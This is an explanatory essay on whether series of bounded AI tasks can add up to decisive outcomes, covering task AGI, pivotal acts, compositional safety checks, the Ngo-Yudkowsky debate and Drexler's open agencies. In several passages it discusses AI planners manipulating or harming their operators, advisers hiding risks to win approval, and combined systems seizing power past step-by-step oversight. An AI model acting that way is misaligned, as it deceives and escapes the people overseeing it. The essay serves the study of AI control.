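# Can a series of limited AI tasks add up to a decisive outcome?

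## Bounded tasks, decisive outcomes and the question of adding them up

A bounded task is a job that someone can finish with limited effort, time and resources. Some AI safety researchers want people to use very capable AI systems only for jobs of this kind. A human would give an order, the system would carry it out and stop, and somebody would check the result before the next order. Nobody would give a system a large, open-ended assignment such as winning a war or ending disease.

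People who favour this arrangement usually still want the series of tasks to achieve something large. This raises the question of whether small, finite jobs can add up to what a single dangerous assignment might produce, such as a new weapon, automated AI research or a lasting shift in the balance of power. If they can, it also matters where the danger lies. The planner is the person, group or system that chooses the tasks, their order and their purpose. An executor carries out one task. The planner may have a far-reaching aim even if every executor does something modest and stops.

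### What makes a task bounded

The standard illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who took it from Disney's *Fantasia*. In the film, an apprentice sorcerer enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. In a Stanford talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), Yudkowsky replaced the broomstick with a capable robot whose goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

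An order to make the cauldron as full as possible plainly has no end, but this goal seems to have one, because nothing scores higher than 1. The version in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), looks tamer still. It has a deadline of 1 p.m., and 90 percent full counts as full. Yet the goal is still unbounded for a robot that maximizes its expected score. Such a robot can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera or its memory may be faulty. The probability of success therefore stays a little below 1, and one more bucket raises it slightly. If π1, π2, π3 and so on are plans that use more and more effort, then

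Pr(full | π1) < Pr(full | π2) < Pr(full | π3) < ...

and the robot always prefers the plan that uses everything it has.

The fix is to let the robot carry out any plan that "fills the cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability". It can then find one such plan, execute it and stop, because no other plan counts as better. The 90 percent limits how much water the job requires and the 95 percent limits how much certainty it requires, so both numbers are necessary.

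This provides less safety than it may seem to. Flooding the whole workshop also satisfies the rule, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron on time and wrecks the world after 1 p.m. The robot may also contain a subprocess with an unbounded goal, such as using memory as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, added that a system that needs only a "good enough" result might rewrite itself as a maximizer, since a maximizer would meet the same standard. His example is an order to paint every car on Earth pink. A safe system would paint the cars and do nothing else. It would not paint everything that might conceivably be a car, leave self-replicating machines behind, or acquire new resources without asking. It would also have an abort button that stopped both the system and any machines it had built.

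### Task AGI and oracles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability across many kinds of work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task AGI as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie" and the contrasting design a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term aims in the world.

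The entry lists several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe:

- It can put questions to its users before and during a task.
- It needs only enough power for the task at hand, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Each task comes to an end in a limited region of space and time.
- Its users have less to specify. Explaining "cure cancer" so that no patient dies of the cure is hard, but it is probably easier than explaining everything that people value.

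The claim about limited power is the shakiest. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI* that a general system doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders cannot simply make one strong and the other weak. The abilities that let a system do many harmless tasks well may also let it do harmful ones. Whatever the builders manage to limit, users of a task AGI still face an ongoing temptation to misuse it.

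An oracle is a narrower design, which Arbital's *Oracle* describes as a kind of genie that only answers questions. One extreme version would report only whether a given theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to the entry, people might be able to build such a system safely, but there is no apparent way to save the world with it. Restrictions that make a single answer harmless also tend to make it unimportant, so any large effect would have to come from what people do with many answers. Much of the interest in series of tasks comes from this trade-off.

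That leaves the planner with a lot to do. In a discussion attached to the entry on task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky explained that a genie does no long-range forecasting and that "that part is up to the humans". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that a system that needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially if the humans must consult AI systems to decide. He preferred a system that predicts what its users would order and asks them only occasionally. The two designs differ in who does the planning, but both produce a series of short-term tasks, so an observer who looked at one task at a time could not tell them apart.

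### What counts as decisive

A decisive outcome settles a strategic contest or ends a danger in a way that others cannot easily undo. People often picture it as a single event. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned a US Senate subcommittee that a "decisive wonder weapon" might suddenly emerge from AGI.

A decisive outcome can also accumulate without any single decisive step. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study by the American research organization RAND, distinguishes a temporary lead from one that rivals can no longer contest. Under some assumptions, technology spreads, rivals invest and the leader's advantage fades. Under others, the leader earns more, builds more infrastructure and gathers more data from use, so even a modest lead compounds into dominance. This does not require self-improving AI. RAND treats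 the advantage as a property of interacting economic systems, not something marked by a single technical threshold. The simulation does not establish which assumptions fit the real economy.

Writers on AI alignment use the more specific term "pivotal act" for an action, usually imagined as performed with powerful AI, that stops others from building AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and he holds that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. Researchers try to use the term strictly, excluding work that is merely helpful, such as the proofs a theorem-proving oracle might contribute to mathematics.

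*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) argues for pursuing a pivotal outcome without relying on a single pivotal act. One example would be a far more secure internet, together with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed all this, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part, Critch would call it a pivotal process, which he thought safer because the change would come piecemeal and frighten rivals less. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would operate the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He argued that the plan sounded milder than his own mainly because it was vaguer. He has a point about the combined result, since a network that can shut down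 any computer on Earth is equally powerful however many parties built it. But Critch's version does change who has to agree, because each participant can decline, while the executors in a series controlled by one planner cannot.

### Why passing every check may not be enough

Suppose a planner sets n tasks, and their results are x1, ..., xn. After each task somebody applies a step check, a test of that one result before the next task begins. Write the checks as C1(x1), ..., Cn(xn). What people care about in the end is some property of all the results together, P(x1, ..., xn). The checks guarantee P only if P follows from them, that is, only if

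C1(x1) and C2(x2) and ... and Cn(xn) together imply P(x1, ..., xn)

for every combination of results that could arise. P might be "the machine works", in which case the question is whether small tasks can achieve a large result. It might equally be "nobody comes to harm", and then the question is whether a series of approved steps is safe. A series can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

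A person who can repay $30,000 in all might apply to ten lenders for $10,000 each. Each lender checks whether the applicant could repay that one loan, correctly concludes that they could, and approves it. The borrower now owes $100,000. Here P is the condition that the loans total no more than $30,000, or x1 + ... + x10 ≤ $30,000. P does not follow from ten separate findings that each loan is affordable, and examining any one application more closely would not have helped.

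The lenders could fix this in two ways. They could cap every loan at $3,000, so that even ten loans stay within the limit. P would then follow from the separate checks, but the lenders would turn away a customer who wants a single loan of $10,000 and could easily repay it. Or they could keep a shared register, so that the check on loan i also covers the earlier loans and becomes Ci(x1, ..., xi). They would then approve three loans and refuse the fourth. This is much less wasteful, but every lender has to report to the register, and somebody has to know to watch the running total.

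American "buy now, pay later" lending, in which shoppers repay a purchase in a few interest-free instalments, is similar in that outsiders lacked a view of the total. Lenders had typically not reported the loans to the national credit bureaus, so outsiders could not measure how far borrowers were stacking loans across firms until the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau matched lenders' applications to credit records. Its January 2025 study, *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt*, found that more than three-fifths of these borrowers had held several such loans at once at some point in 2022, and that a third had borrowed from more than one provider. Holding several loans does not mean that a borrower cannot repay them.

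Loans add up gradually, and a careful observer might see trouble coming. Other combinations change all at once when the last part is added. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal case with three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden and becomes available only to someone who has both u1 and u2. An AI agent with only u1 or only u2 is safe, but two such agents can reach f together if each has the capability the other lacks. Spera, who works at a company with a provisional patent on the method, acknowledged that security engineers have studied the phenomenon for decades. The paper's data are more informative than its proof, which takes a few lines. In 42.6 percent of 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several software tools, at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. That figure measures how common the structure is in ordinary work,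 not how often it does harm.

Checking tasks in pairs would catch Spera's example but not every unsafe combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), a study of updates to the software around AI models, found sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026) likewise concluded in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents which are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group.

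Omissions can accumulate too. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Christiano's plan to let a system predict its users' orders. Suppose a human would say a certain important thing about once in a hundred rounds. In any given round, the best prediction is that the human will not say it, so a check of that prediction would find nothing wrong. After a hundred rounds, nobody has said it, and the result could be catastrophic. Christiano expected most such errors to be harmless as long as the humans behaved responsibly, and the two did not settle the matter.

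Checks on parts can still be useful. Programmers routinely verify the modules of a large program one at a time, and *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) contains a theorem that gives conditions under which this works. Each module has an interface that specifies what the module may assume about the others and what it guarantees to them. If each module is safe on those terms and the interfaces match, the combined program is safe, and the proofs for the separate modules don't have to be redone. The checks work because they are designed to account for how the modules interact. They also test a precise property, such as "the program never reaches an error state", whereas "the world is no more dangerous afterwards" lacks that precision.

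### Four questions to ask of any series

Real cases seldom have a formula for P. Answering four simpler questions gives much of the same information, and the example of the borrower with ten loans shows how they work.

- Who chose the sequence? The borrower did. Each lender decided on one loan and had no part in the plan.
- Who could see the whole? Only the borrower, unless the lenders kept a register. If nobody but the planner knows all the results, nobody else can judge P.
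- What did each check cover? One applicant's ability to repay one loan. A check can be accurate, honest and strict and still concern the wrong thing.
- Who could have stopped it? Any lender could have refused its own loan, but the borrower could then have gone to another lender. Keeping the debt to $30,000 would have taken seven refusals out of ten, from firms that had no reason to refuse. Timing matters as well, because whoever discovers the total after the tenth loan can only deal with the consequences.

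## A plan written by AI and carried out by people: the Ngo and Yudkowsky exchange of 2021

One way to keep an AI to bounded tasks is to have it write plans and leave people to carry them out. The AI is finished once it has written its answer, and nothing more happens unless somebody acts on it. In an online chat on 5 and 8 September 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued about how much safety this adds. Ngo thought it might add a good deal, and Yudkowsky thought it added little. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the chat, and Ngo and Yudkowsky later published the log.

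Earlier writing on oracles had covered part of the problem. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pointed out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warned that some answers would be hard to verify and might advance a plan the user knew nothing about. The 2021 exchange went further because Ngo kept proposing more restricted planners, and Yudkowsky kept asking what each one would be good for.

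Yudkowsky began by guessing that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few developers had dangerously powerful AGI. He thought one of them would have to perform a pivotal act in that time, or somebody else would destroy the world. Ngo accepted this standard for the sake of argument, though he said it "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky later asked readers not to call any of his answers his main argument, since he had fitted them to Ngo's questions.

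### From written plans to hypothetical ones

On the first day Ngo distinguished AI that solves intellectual problems from AI that tries to achieve things in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output achieves something in the world, whatever the programmers call it. Three days later Ngo made the idea more precise by imagining a system that can make much better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at".

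Yudkowsky replied by asking how the system would choose which plans to show, and why it would matter that its output went through a person. His example was an AI that designs microscopic machines and expresses the design as DNA sequences. A laboratory that makes proteins would build the same thing whether the AI emailed it the sequences or a person read them off a screen and typed them into the same email.

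He chose a case in which the person only types. Someone who understood the sequences could refuse to send them, so the example shows that having people carry out a plan adds no safety if they don't understand it. It doesn't show how much people could understand.

Ngo then asked why a planner couldn't work like the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognizes objects, which identifies a cat without trying to bring anything about. He expected the objection that if trainers reward plans people rate highly, the system may learn to write plans that earn high ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky supposed, for the sake of argument, that the trainers had avoided this and got exactly what they asked for. He replied that the system would still write plans that steered events towards a chosen result when people followed them. He located the danger in "the work you're trying to do", whatever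 kind of system did it, and said that a mindless time machine that output whichever instructions led to the result would be just as dangerous.

Ngo's next design was a planner for hypothetical situations. It takes a description of a situation and a goal, and it returns a plan that would work there. If nobody is actually in that situation, the planner is not pursuing anything in the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that this made sense and that such a system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He gave several reasons for the second half of that judgement:

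- Training on hypothetical cases might not produce a system that is concerned only with hypothetical cases.
- A plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in an imagined situation might do the same to its actual readers.
- Somebody could describe the real world to the planner as if it were one more hypothetical case. Nothing inside the planner would have to change.

Soares expected readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer, so he meant that a user could connect the plans to action with almost no effort.

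That is a good reason not to treat the planner as harmless. It doesn't show that a planner nobody connects to anything is as dangerous as one that acts, and it makes the person using the planner important. In November 2021, during a discussion with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, drafted a summary of Ngo's view. Shah wrote that limited AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo rejected this, saying that plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world.

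Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a planner that spent 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 percent was far too much, because a system that designs microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even that share of its time on how to kill its operators.

### The dilemma

Ngo's last restriction was to have the AI give only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could write such a program at once, with a single line that printed a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. It would be perfectly safe but useless. If Ngo had a better high-level plan in mind, Yudkowsky asked, why was it so hard to think of that nobody was already following it?

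His reply can be set out as an argument:

1. Nobody has yet carried out a plan that stops everyone from building world-destroying AI.
2. If people could find such a plan by themselves, they would already have used it.
3. So any plan that would work is too hard for people to find.
4. An AI that finds one must therefore search through possible actions and their consequences better than people can.
5. A search that powerful is dangerous unless its builders have aimed it correctly, whoever carries out the plan.
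6. So an AI that writes a plan that would work is dangerous by default.

The words "by default" matter because Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected people who summarized him as saying that safe planners were impossible. He thought that people could build one with a textbook from a century in the future, but that without it they would not work out the methods in time.

Ngo and Yudkowsky applied the dilemma to two examples. Ngo suggested that AI might help monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could cooperate without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that AI would do little of the work, so people could start now if the plan were feasible. He also said that countries would not accept enough monitoring for it to succeed. Ngo also suggested using AI to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would persuade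 world leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky replied that this amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to make safe.

The second answer overlooks that evidence can persuade people because it is good evidence. A laboratory that catches an AI disabling its own safeguards doesn't need superhuman rhetoric to report it. Ngo did not press the point. He said that he and Yudkowsky probably disagreed about geopolitics and that he would rather discuss how minds work. As a result, they discussed premise 2, a claim about what people and governments would do, much less than premise 5.

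### The claim that no weak act is enough

Yudkowsky stated the conclusion more generally in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He defined a "pivotal weak act" as something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, that people cannot already do without it, and that would stop any other AI from destroying the world a year later. He claimed that no such act exists, because preventing every other group from building AGI takes a great deal of power, and those groups are about as capable as the one trying to stop them.

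In two other items on the list, Yudkowsky argued against particular ways around the claim. An AI cannot learn a pivotal act through millions of safe, easily repeated attempts, because other people would notice before it had failed a thousand times to destroy the world's GPUs. He also argued that people cannot make the act safe by checking the AI's output first, because they could work out all the effects of a plan in advance only if the AI were much weaker than they were in that field.

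Yudkowsky's claim is hard to prove, since a single example would refute it, and his evidence is mostly that people have searched for one and found none. The claim also considers acts only one at a time. *AGI Ruin* calls for an AI that can do "some single very large thing", but a hundred weak acts might together do what none of them could do alone.

Paul Christiano objected to this assumption in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought AI could greatly reduce the danger without any act being pivotal. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and use up the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow quickly. He also pointed out that a laboratory powerful enough to confiscate the world's chips could impose whatever else it liked, and that governments would see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence. Christiano noted that he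 was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them, so his list does not settle the matter, but it raises the possibility that premise 2 fails when the plan is a long series of ordinary jobs.

### Plans that need workers

People may know what to do but lack the labour to do it. Suppose a plan consists of a million separate tasks, each of which takes a qualified person one day. A thousand such people would need 1,000 working days, or about four years. If an AI worked at the same pace, 100,000 copies would finish in ten days. Nobody needed a dangerous search to find this plan, but without AI, people could still miss a two-year deadline for carrying it out.

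Shah had suggested, among other things, that AI could help alignment researchers by reviewing the literature. Yudkowsky replied that if this could save the world, people ought to be spending at least $50 million on it already. When people proposed a weak use of AGI, he liked to ask why they didn't start right away with humans. Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that literature reviews were not the important case, though Shah thought that spending $50 million on good assistants might be reasonable.

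The question helps identify plans that would achieve nothing however many people worked on them. It is a weaker objection to the plan with a million tasks, because $50 million cannot hire people who have not yet been trained, or shorten four years to ten days. The plan's backers should start now, but whether they finish might still depend on AI.

The value of extra labour also depends on whether rivals get it too. If every rival's workforce grows a hundredfold, the extra labour doesn't help a group stay ahead of the others, but it greatly helps a group that needs a fixed amount of work done, such as repairing every known flaw in a piece of software. Yudkowsky's pivotal acts are mostly contests between rivals, which is one reason he expected so little from weak systems.

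More labour also can't make up for a missing idea. Shah's more serious proposals were to have AI describe the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, and search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that such work might produce better evidence that an AI was planning to kill people, but wouldn't produce a way to build one that wasn't. Shah answered that developers could use the inputs that caused misbehaviour to retrain the system, but neither persuaded the other.

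### Checking a plan and finding one

The dilemma is also weaker if people can recognize a good plan they could not have found. Few people can quickly find the two primes that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Christiano thought that checking was much easier than finding in almost every area of research and development, and that Yudkowsky was far too confident that people couldn't check an AI's proposals.

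Shah argued that if an AI only states its plans, one of them can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people following it to realize where it leads. Producing such a plan takes more ability than doing harm directly, so the arrangement raises the level of ability at which disaster becomes possible. Shah thought there was a real chance that the increase was large enough. Yudkowsky replied that this was no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough for people to save the world by following them, and that an AI with weaker plans would be useless.

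The two sides have different kinds of check in mind. Multiplying 83 by 97 fully checks the claim that they are factors of 8,051, but a test of a new drug may show that it shrinks tumours without showing what else it does. Yudkowsky's doubts concern cases like the drug, where a plan's effects depend on a world that people only partly understand.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives another reason to doubt the reviewer. In it Raymond Arnold retold, in partly fictional form, a conversation with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. They imagined asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth's argument was about the set of all possible plans, before any AI chooses one:

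- Most possible plans simply fail.
- Most of those that work involve gathering resources and pursuing the goal past whatever obstacles arise, because this helps with almost any difficult goal.
- Human values are complicated, so few of these plans happen to respect them.

Wentworth thought that harmless plans would be so rare that the hard part would be finding one at all, whereas people tend to picture an oracle that offers 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable. Arnold added that a reader might not recognize a harmful plan, and might have to go through a great many plans before reaching a good one.

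How much a reviewer's approval tells us depends on the proportion of plans that are harmless. Suppose a reviewer always approves a harmless plan and wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If half of a million plans are harmless, the reviewer approves 500,000 harmless plans and 500 harmful ones, so an approved plan is very probably harmless. If only one of the million is harmless, the reviewer approves that one and about 1,000 harmful ones, so with the same error rate, an approved plan is almost certainly harmful.

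Nobody knows which picture is closer to the truth. An AI trained on human writing doesn't pick at random from all possible plans, and most plans people write down don't involve seizing power, so training can greatly raise the share of harmless plans. Arnold worried that training an oracle to produce plans that seem reasonable might instead teach it to disguise the bad ones.

### Where does the danger begin?

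Ngo replied by taking Arnold's text and replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. He listed nine, running from the plainly safe to the plainly dangerous:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
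- G: take over the United States
- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

Wentworth's argument has the same form in every case. It fails for chess, because chess programs search through moves and their consequences without trying to acquire anything. Ngo was willing to grant that it succeeds for the galaxy. So we cannot tell from its form whether it succeeds for a cure for cancer, which is what Ngo wanted to know.

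One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On this view, an AI might safely solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, whereas founding a company is hard and requires constant interaction with the world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Other commenters objected that a sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous even at chess, since it could gather computers or drug its opponent to ensure a win. Ngo agreed but said he was asking what the first AI able to do each task would be like. He hoped that it would be much better at science than at taking over the world. Evolution shaped humans more for struggles over power than for science, so an AI with a different history might have the opposite strengths.

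Ngo and Yudkowsky held similar views on task C, but disagreed about the tasks in the middle of the list. Ngo guessed that Wentworth's argument fails for task C too. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that a fairly shallow system might prove difficult theorems, though he doubted that theorems alone could save the world.

### Spreading the difficulty over many steps

A planner might get to the middle of the list without using any AI that could do such a task alone. Christiano expected something like this. He thought early transformative AI would learn from small tasks with quick feedback, and large projects would then combine many of the resulting abilities, at first with a lot of human involvement. He thought Yudkowsky's objection that an AI can't practise an entire huge project applied to a system that nobody was likely to build.

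On the first day of the 2021 exchange, Ngo had described an AI suited to carrying out a plan. It would reason well about experiments that took hours or days, but would forget what it was doing after a week or a month because nobody had trained it to keep going for longer. Yudkowsky replied that limiting an AI's attention span was one of the obvious precautions, though he didn't think that all such precautions together would make a pivotal act safe. He also doubted that the limit would hold, because one language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) had turned out to handle about 4,000. He then asked what people would do with an AI they had weakened in this way.

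Ngo asked how designing microscopic machines differed from predicting the shapes of proteins, which the AI system AlphaFold 2 does. Yudkowsky replied that if the two didn't involve different kinds of problem, then perhaps people could "just safely go do that" with an improved AlphaFold. He thought the problems did differ, but he was conceding that narrow, safe work could add up to a pivotal act if the act could be broken down into narrow problems.

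Splitting a project into tasks makes it easier to the extent that checking each step shows whether the whole is any closer to done. Suppose a burglar is trying to open a combination lock with 20 dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. If every dial clicks when it reaches the right number, he needs at most 200 tries. If the lock stays silent until all 20 are right, there are 10²⁰ combinations to go through. Both locks have 20 dials, but the burglar can solve them one at a time only if each one clicks.

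Some projects offer many chances to check that a step has worked. For example, an engineer can test an engine before anyone builds the aircraft. A move against a rival offers fewer, because the rival reacts and may prevent a second attempt. The planner then has to judge in advance which sequence of tasks will work, and this may be hard even if each task is easy. Choosing the tasks or their order may be the part that needs a powerful search.

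Soares made a related point in his notes on the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Saving the world seemed to him to require long sequences of clever actions, because if short sequences of simple ones were enough, people could just start on them. A plan that works in many circumstances also needs ways to notice problems and correct course. He imagined written instructions for a start-up that succeeded almost every time anyone followed them. The instructions would have to explain how to assess competitors and exploit their weaknesses, which would make them worrying regardless of who wrote them.

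People wouldn't need such complete instructions if they consulted an AI after each step and then decided what to do next. Soares thought that this would be easier, but that if it worked, the people and the AI together would still be forcing events towards a target. He compared a good plan to a laser that reaches a distant point despite fog and mirrors. The trouble is that people want the plan to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect it. Bounded tasks help because somebody has to order each new one and can refuse. This protection lasts only while the people giving the orders understand enough to know when to refuse.

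A later conversation between Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, bears on how much the people carrying out the plan would understand. Alfour worried that an AI might become part of a larger system that nobody had made safe. Christiano thought this only moved the difficulty elsewhere, since a proper evaluation of the AI's plans should include their effects on any larger system. But he agreed that an AI with even a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't take place inside the AI. The combination could, in principle, deliberately take power from humanity while the AI contained no representation of that aim, so inspecting the AI between tasks would not reveal it.

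Errors are also more likely in a long series. If one approved step in 1,000 is harmful, and the errors are independent, a series of 1,000 approved steps has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one harmful step. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on whether somebody can notice and undo the harm before the series continues.

### Shell games

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt in *Shell games* (2022), thought that some alignment proposals hide the difficult part the way a street hustler hides a ball under one of several cups. He compared them to designs for perpetual motion machines. In one medieval design, weights swing outwards on one side of a wheel and supposedly keep it turning for ever. When a critic asks what lifts the weights back up, the inventor points to another part of the wheel, then somewhere else once the critic examines that part.

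He suggested asking the designer of any such scheme where the important work gets done:

- What work does the AI do that people can't, and which parts do it?
- How and when does it become able to do that work?
- How does it turn its thinking into large effects on the world?
- What decides the direction of those effects?
- Where do people have to use their judgement, and how much depends on it?

One of Benson-Tilsen's examples closely resembles a series of bounded tasks. Every part of a scheme is too weak to change the world much, but its designer expects the whole to transform the world. Benson-Tilsen accepted that weak parts can make a powerful whole, since a brain is made of neurons that can do very little alone. The mistake is to conclude that the whole must be safe because the parts are weak. Somewhere the system works out how to change the world, and nobody can judge its safety without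 examining how that happens.

Yudkowsky had complained of the same habit in his exchange with Shah. Supporters of a helpful AI can imagine it handing over complete instructions for building microscopic factories when asked how powerful it would be, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Each answer may be true of some AI, but the two answers describe different AIs. Shah replied that stories of disaster were often just as vague, particularly about how anyone would build the dangerous AI and why it would turn out hostile.

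Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that a good scheme might not have fixed answers to his questions, just as a sound building may rest on different beams depending on where people put the furniture. But anyone who proposes a series of tasks should at least be able to say who chooses the next one. If people choose it, the series can achieve only what they can devise with the help of the AI's answers. If an AI chooses it, that AI is doing the planning that worried Yudkowsky, even if every task it assigns is small.

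## Drexler's services and open agencies: a design made of bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has proposed dividing the planning of a large project, as well as the work itself, into bounded tasks. Some AI systems would suggest plans, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose among them. Drexler thinks this arrangement could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, so his proposal is the fullest case that bounded tasks are enough.

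### Services that make new services

Drexler (2019) called his design "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a summary of the same title, Shah (2019) wrote that a service does one job, with limits on what it has to deliver, what it may use and how long it may take.

Drexler limits the task an AI system performs without limiting its ability. His main example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another and is finished. It might translate better if it knew more physics, history and psychology than any human, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

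No single service can do very much, but one of them develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads a new kind of scan, and none exists. The development service would ask the hospital what it needs, suggest designs, train and test a system, and monitor it after delivery. With that service, the collection could take on almost any task, so Drexler calls it "comprehensive" where others would say "general".

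The services would also speed up AI research. Drexler reasoned that AI can gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Each generation of tools would then help build a better one, without the single self-rewriting system that people often imagine. Drexler thought people could set the goals of basic research and watch its results without approving every experiment, so a very important series of tasks would run with nobody choosing each step. He considered this acceptable because basic research affects the outside world only when somebody builds an application from it.

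Drexler expects developers to train services for efficiency as well as quality, which can make a service stop when its job is done. The robot with the cauldron kept pouring because its score had no penalty for extra effort. Suppose its score is instead the probability that the cauldron is full, minus 0.001 for every bucket it pours. It then stops as soon as one more bucket would raise the probability by less than 0.001. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his articles, Drexler accepted that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself. But he argued that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not a goal of that kind.

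This deals with endless effort, but the robot economizes only on what its score includes. If the score counts only the buckets used, the robot has no reason to keep the books beside the cauldron dry, or to buy a bucket when it could steal one. Somebody still has to work out what else the score should include.

Drexler argues that a large job doesn't have to be given to one system. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that medical research consists of many different jobs. Some services would model cells or design experiments, and others would compare funding proposals. Kidnapping people would not help a service whose only task is to predict how a drug binds to a protein. Doctors, patients and regulators would keep their current roles, since ethical approval is part of the work.

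### Building a factory with an open agency

Drexler later described how such services could work together on one large project, an arrangement he called an open agency. He thought a single agent was fine for playing board games or driving a car. An open agency suits projects that need many skills over a long time, and one of his examples is building a factory. Suppose a company wants a factory that can make 500,000 heat pumps a year, and has $400 million and three years to build it.

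The company gives this goal and its limits to several different AI models, which write competing plans. One might suggest a new site near a port and another an old car plant. To produce a plan, a design service turns the request into technical specifications, drafts a design, simulates it, scores the result and tries again. The company will discard most of the plans. Each model's task ends once it has written its plan, and nobody rewards it for defending its work.

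Other models then look for faults. One recalculates the costs, one checks the risk of flooding, and one predicts what neighbours and regulators would object to. Drexler doesn't want them to reduce each plan to a single score, because people may disagree about how much a month's delay is worth. But they can drop any plan that is worse than another in every respect. Suppose three plans remain:

- Plan A costs $380 million and takes 30 months.
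- Plan B costs $300 million and takes 36 months.
- Plan C costs $390 million and takes 33 months.

Plan C is slower and more expensive than plan A, so the critics drop it. The company's directors choose between A and B according to what the company wants.

An AI adviser might manipulate the directors at this point. Drexler's remedy is to change what developers reward. Let V be the value of the outcome if the directors follow the advice, V₀ the value if they don't, and a the probability that they follow it. An adviser trained to bring about good outcomes maximizes

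aV + (1 − a)V₀.

Whenever *V* is greater than *V*₀, the adviser can improve its score by raising *a*, for instance by hiding a risk. Drexler would reward only *V*, the outcome if the directors accept. Since *a* no longer appears in the score, the adviser gains nothing by persuading them. He admitted that competition could bring the problem back, because the advice that sells best may be the most appealing rather than the most accurate. *V* is also hard to measure, since nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have turned out.

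The directors choose plan A, and specialized agents carry it out in small steps. One surveys the ground, one orders steel and one schedules the building work. Each has a budget and a deadline. The agent that orders steel may spend $12 million by the end of March, and then its job is over.

Separate systems compare spending and progress with the plan and report to the directors. In the fifth month, the survey finds contaminated soil. The directors pause the foundations and ask for new plans that start from the present situation. Soares wanted a plan that could overcome every obstacle except its users' attempts to stop it. Drexler thinks an open agency largely avoids this difficulty, because changing the goal only means writing a new prompt, and no system has the job of preserving the old goal. He adds that people already organize large projects this way, including missions to the Moon.

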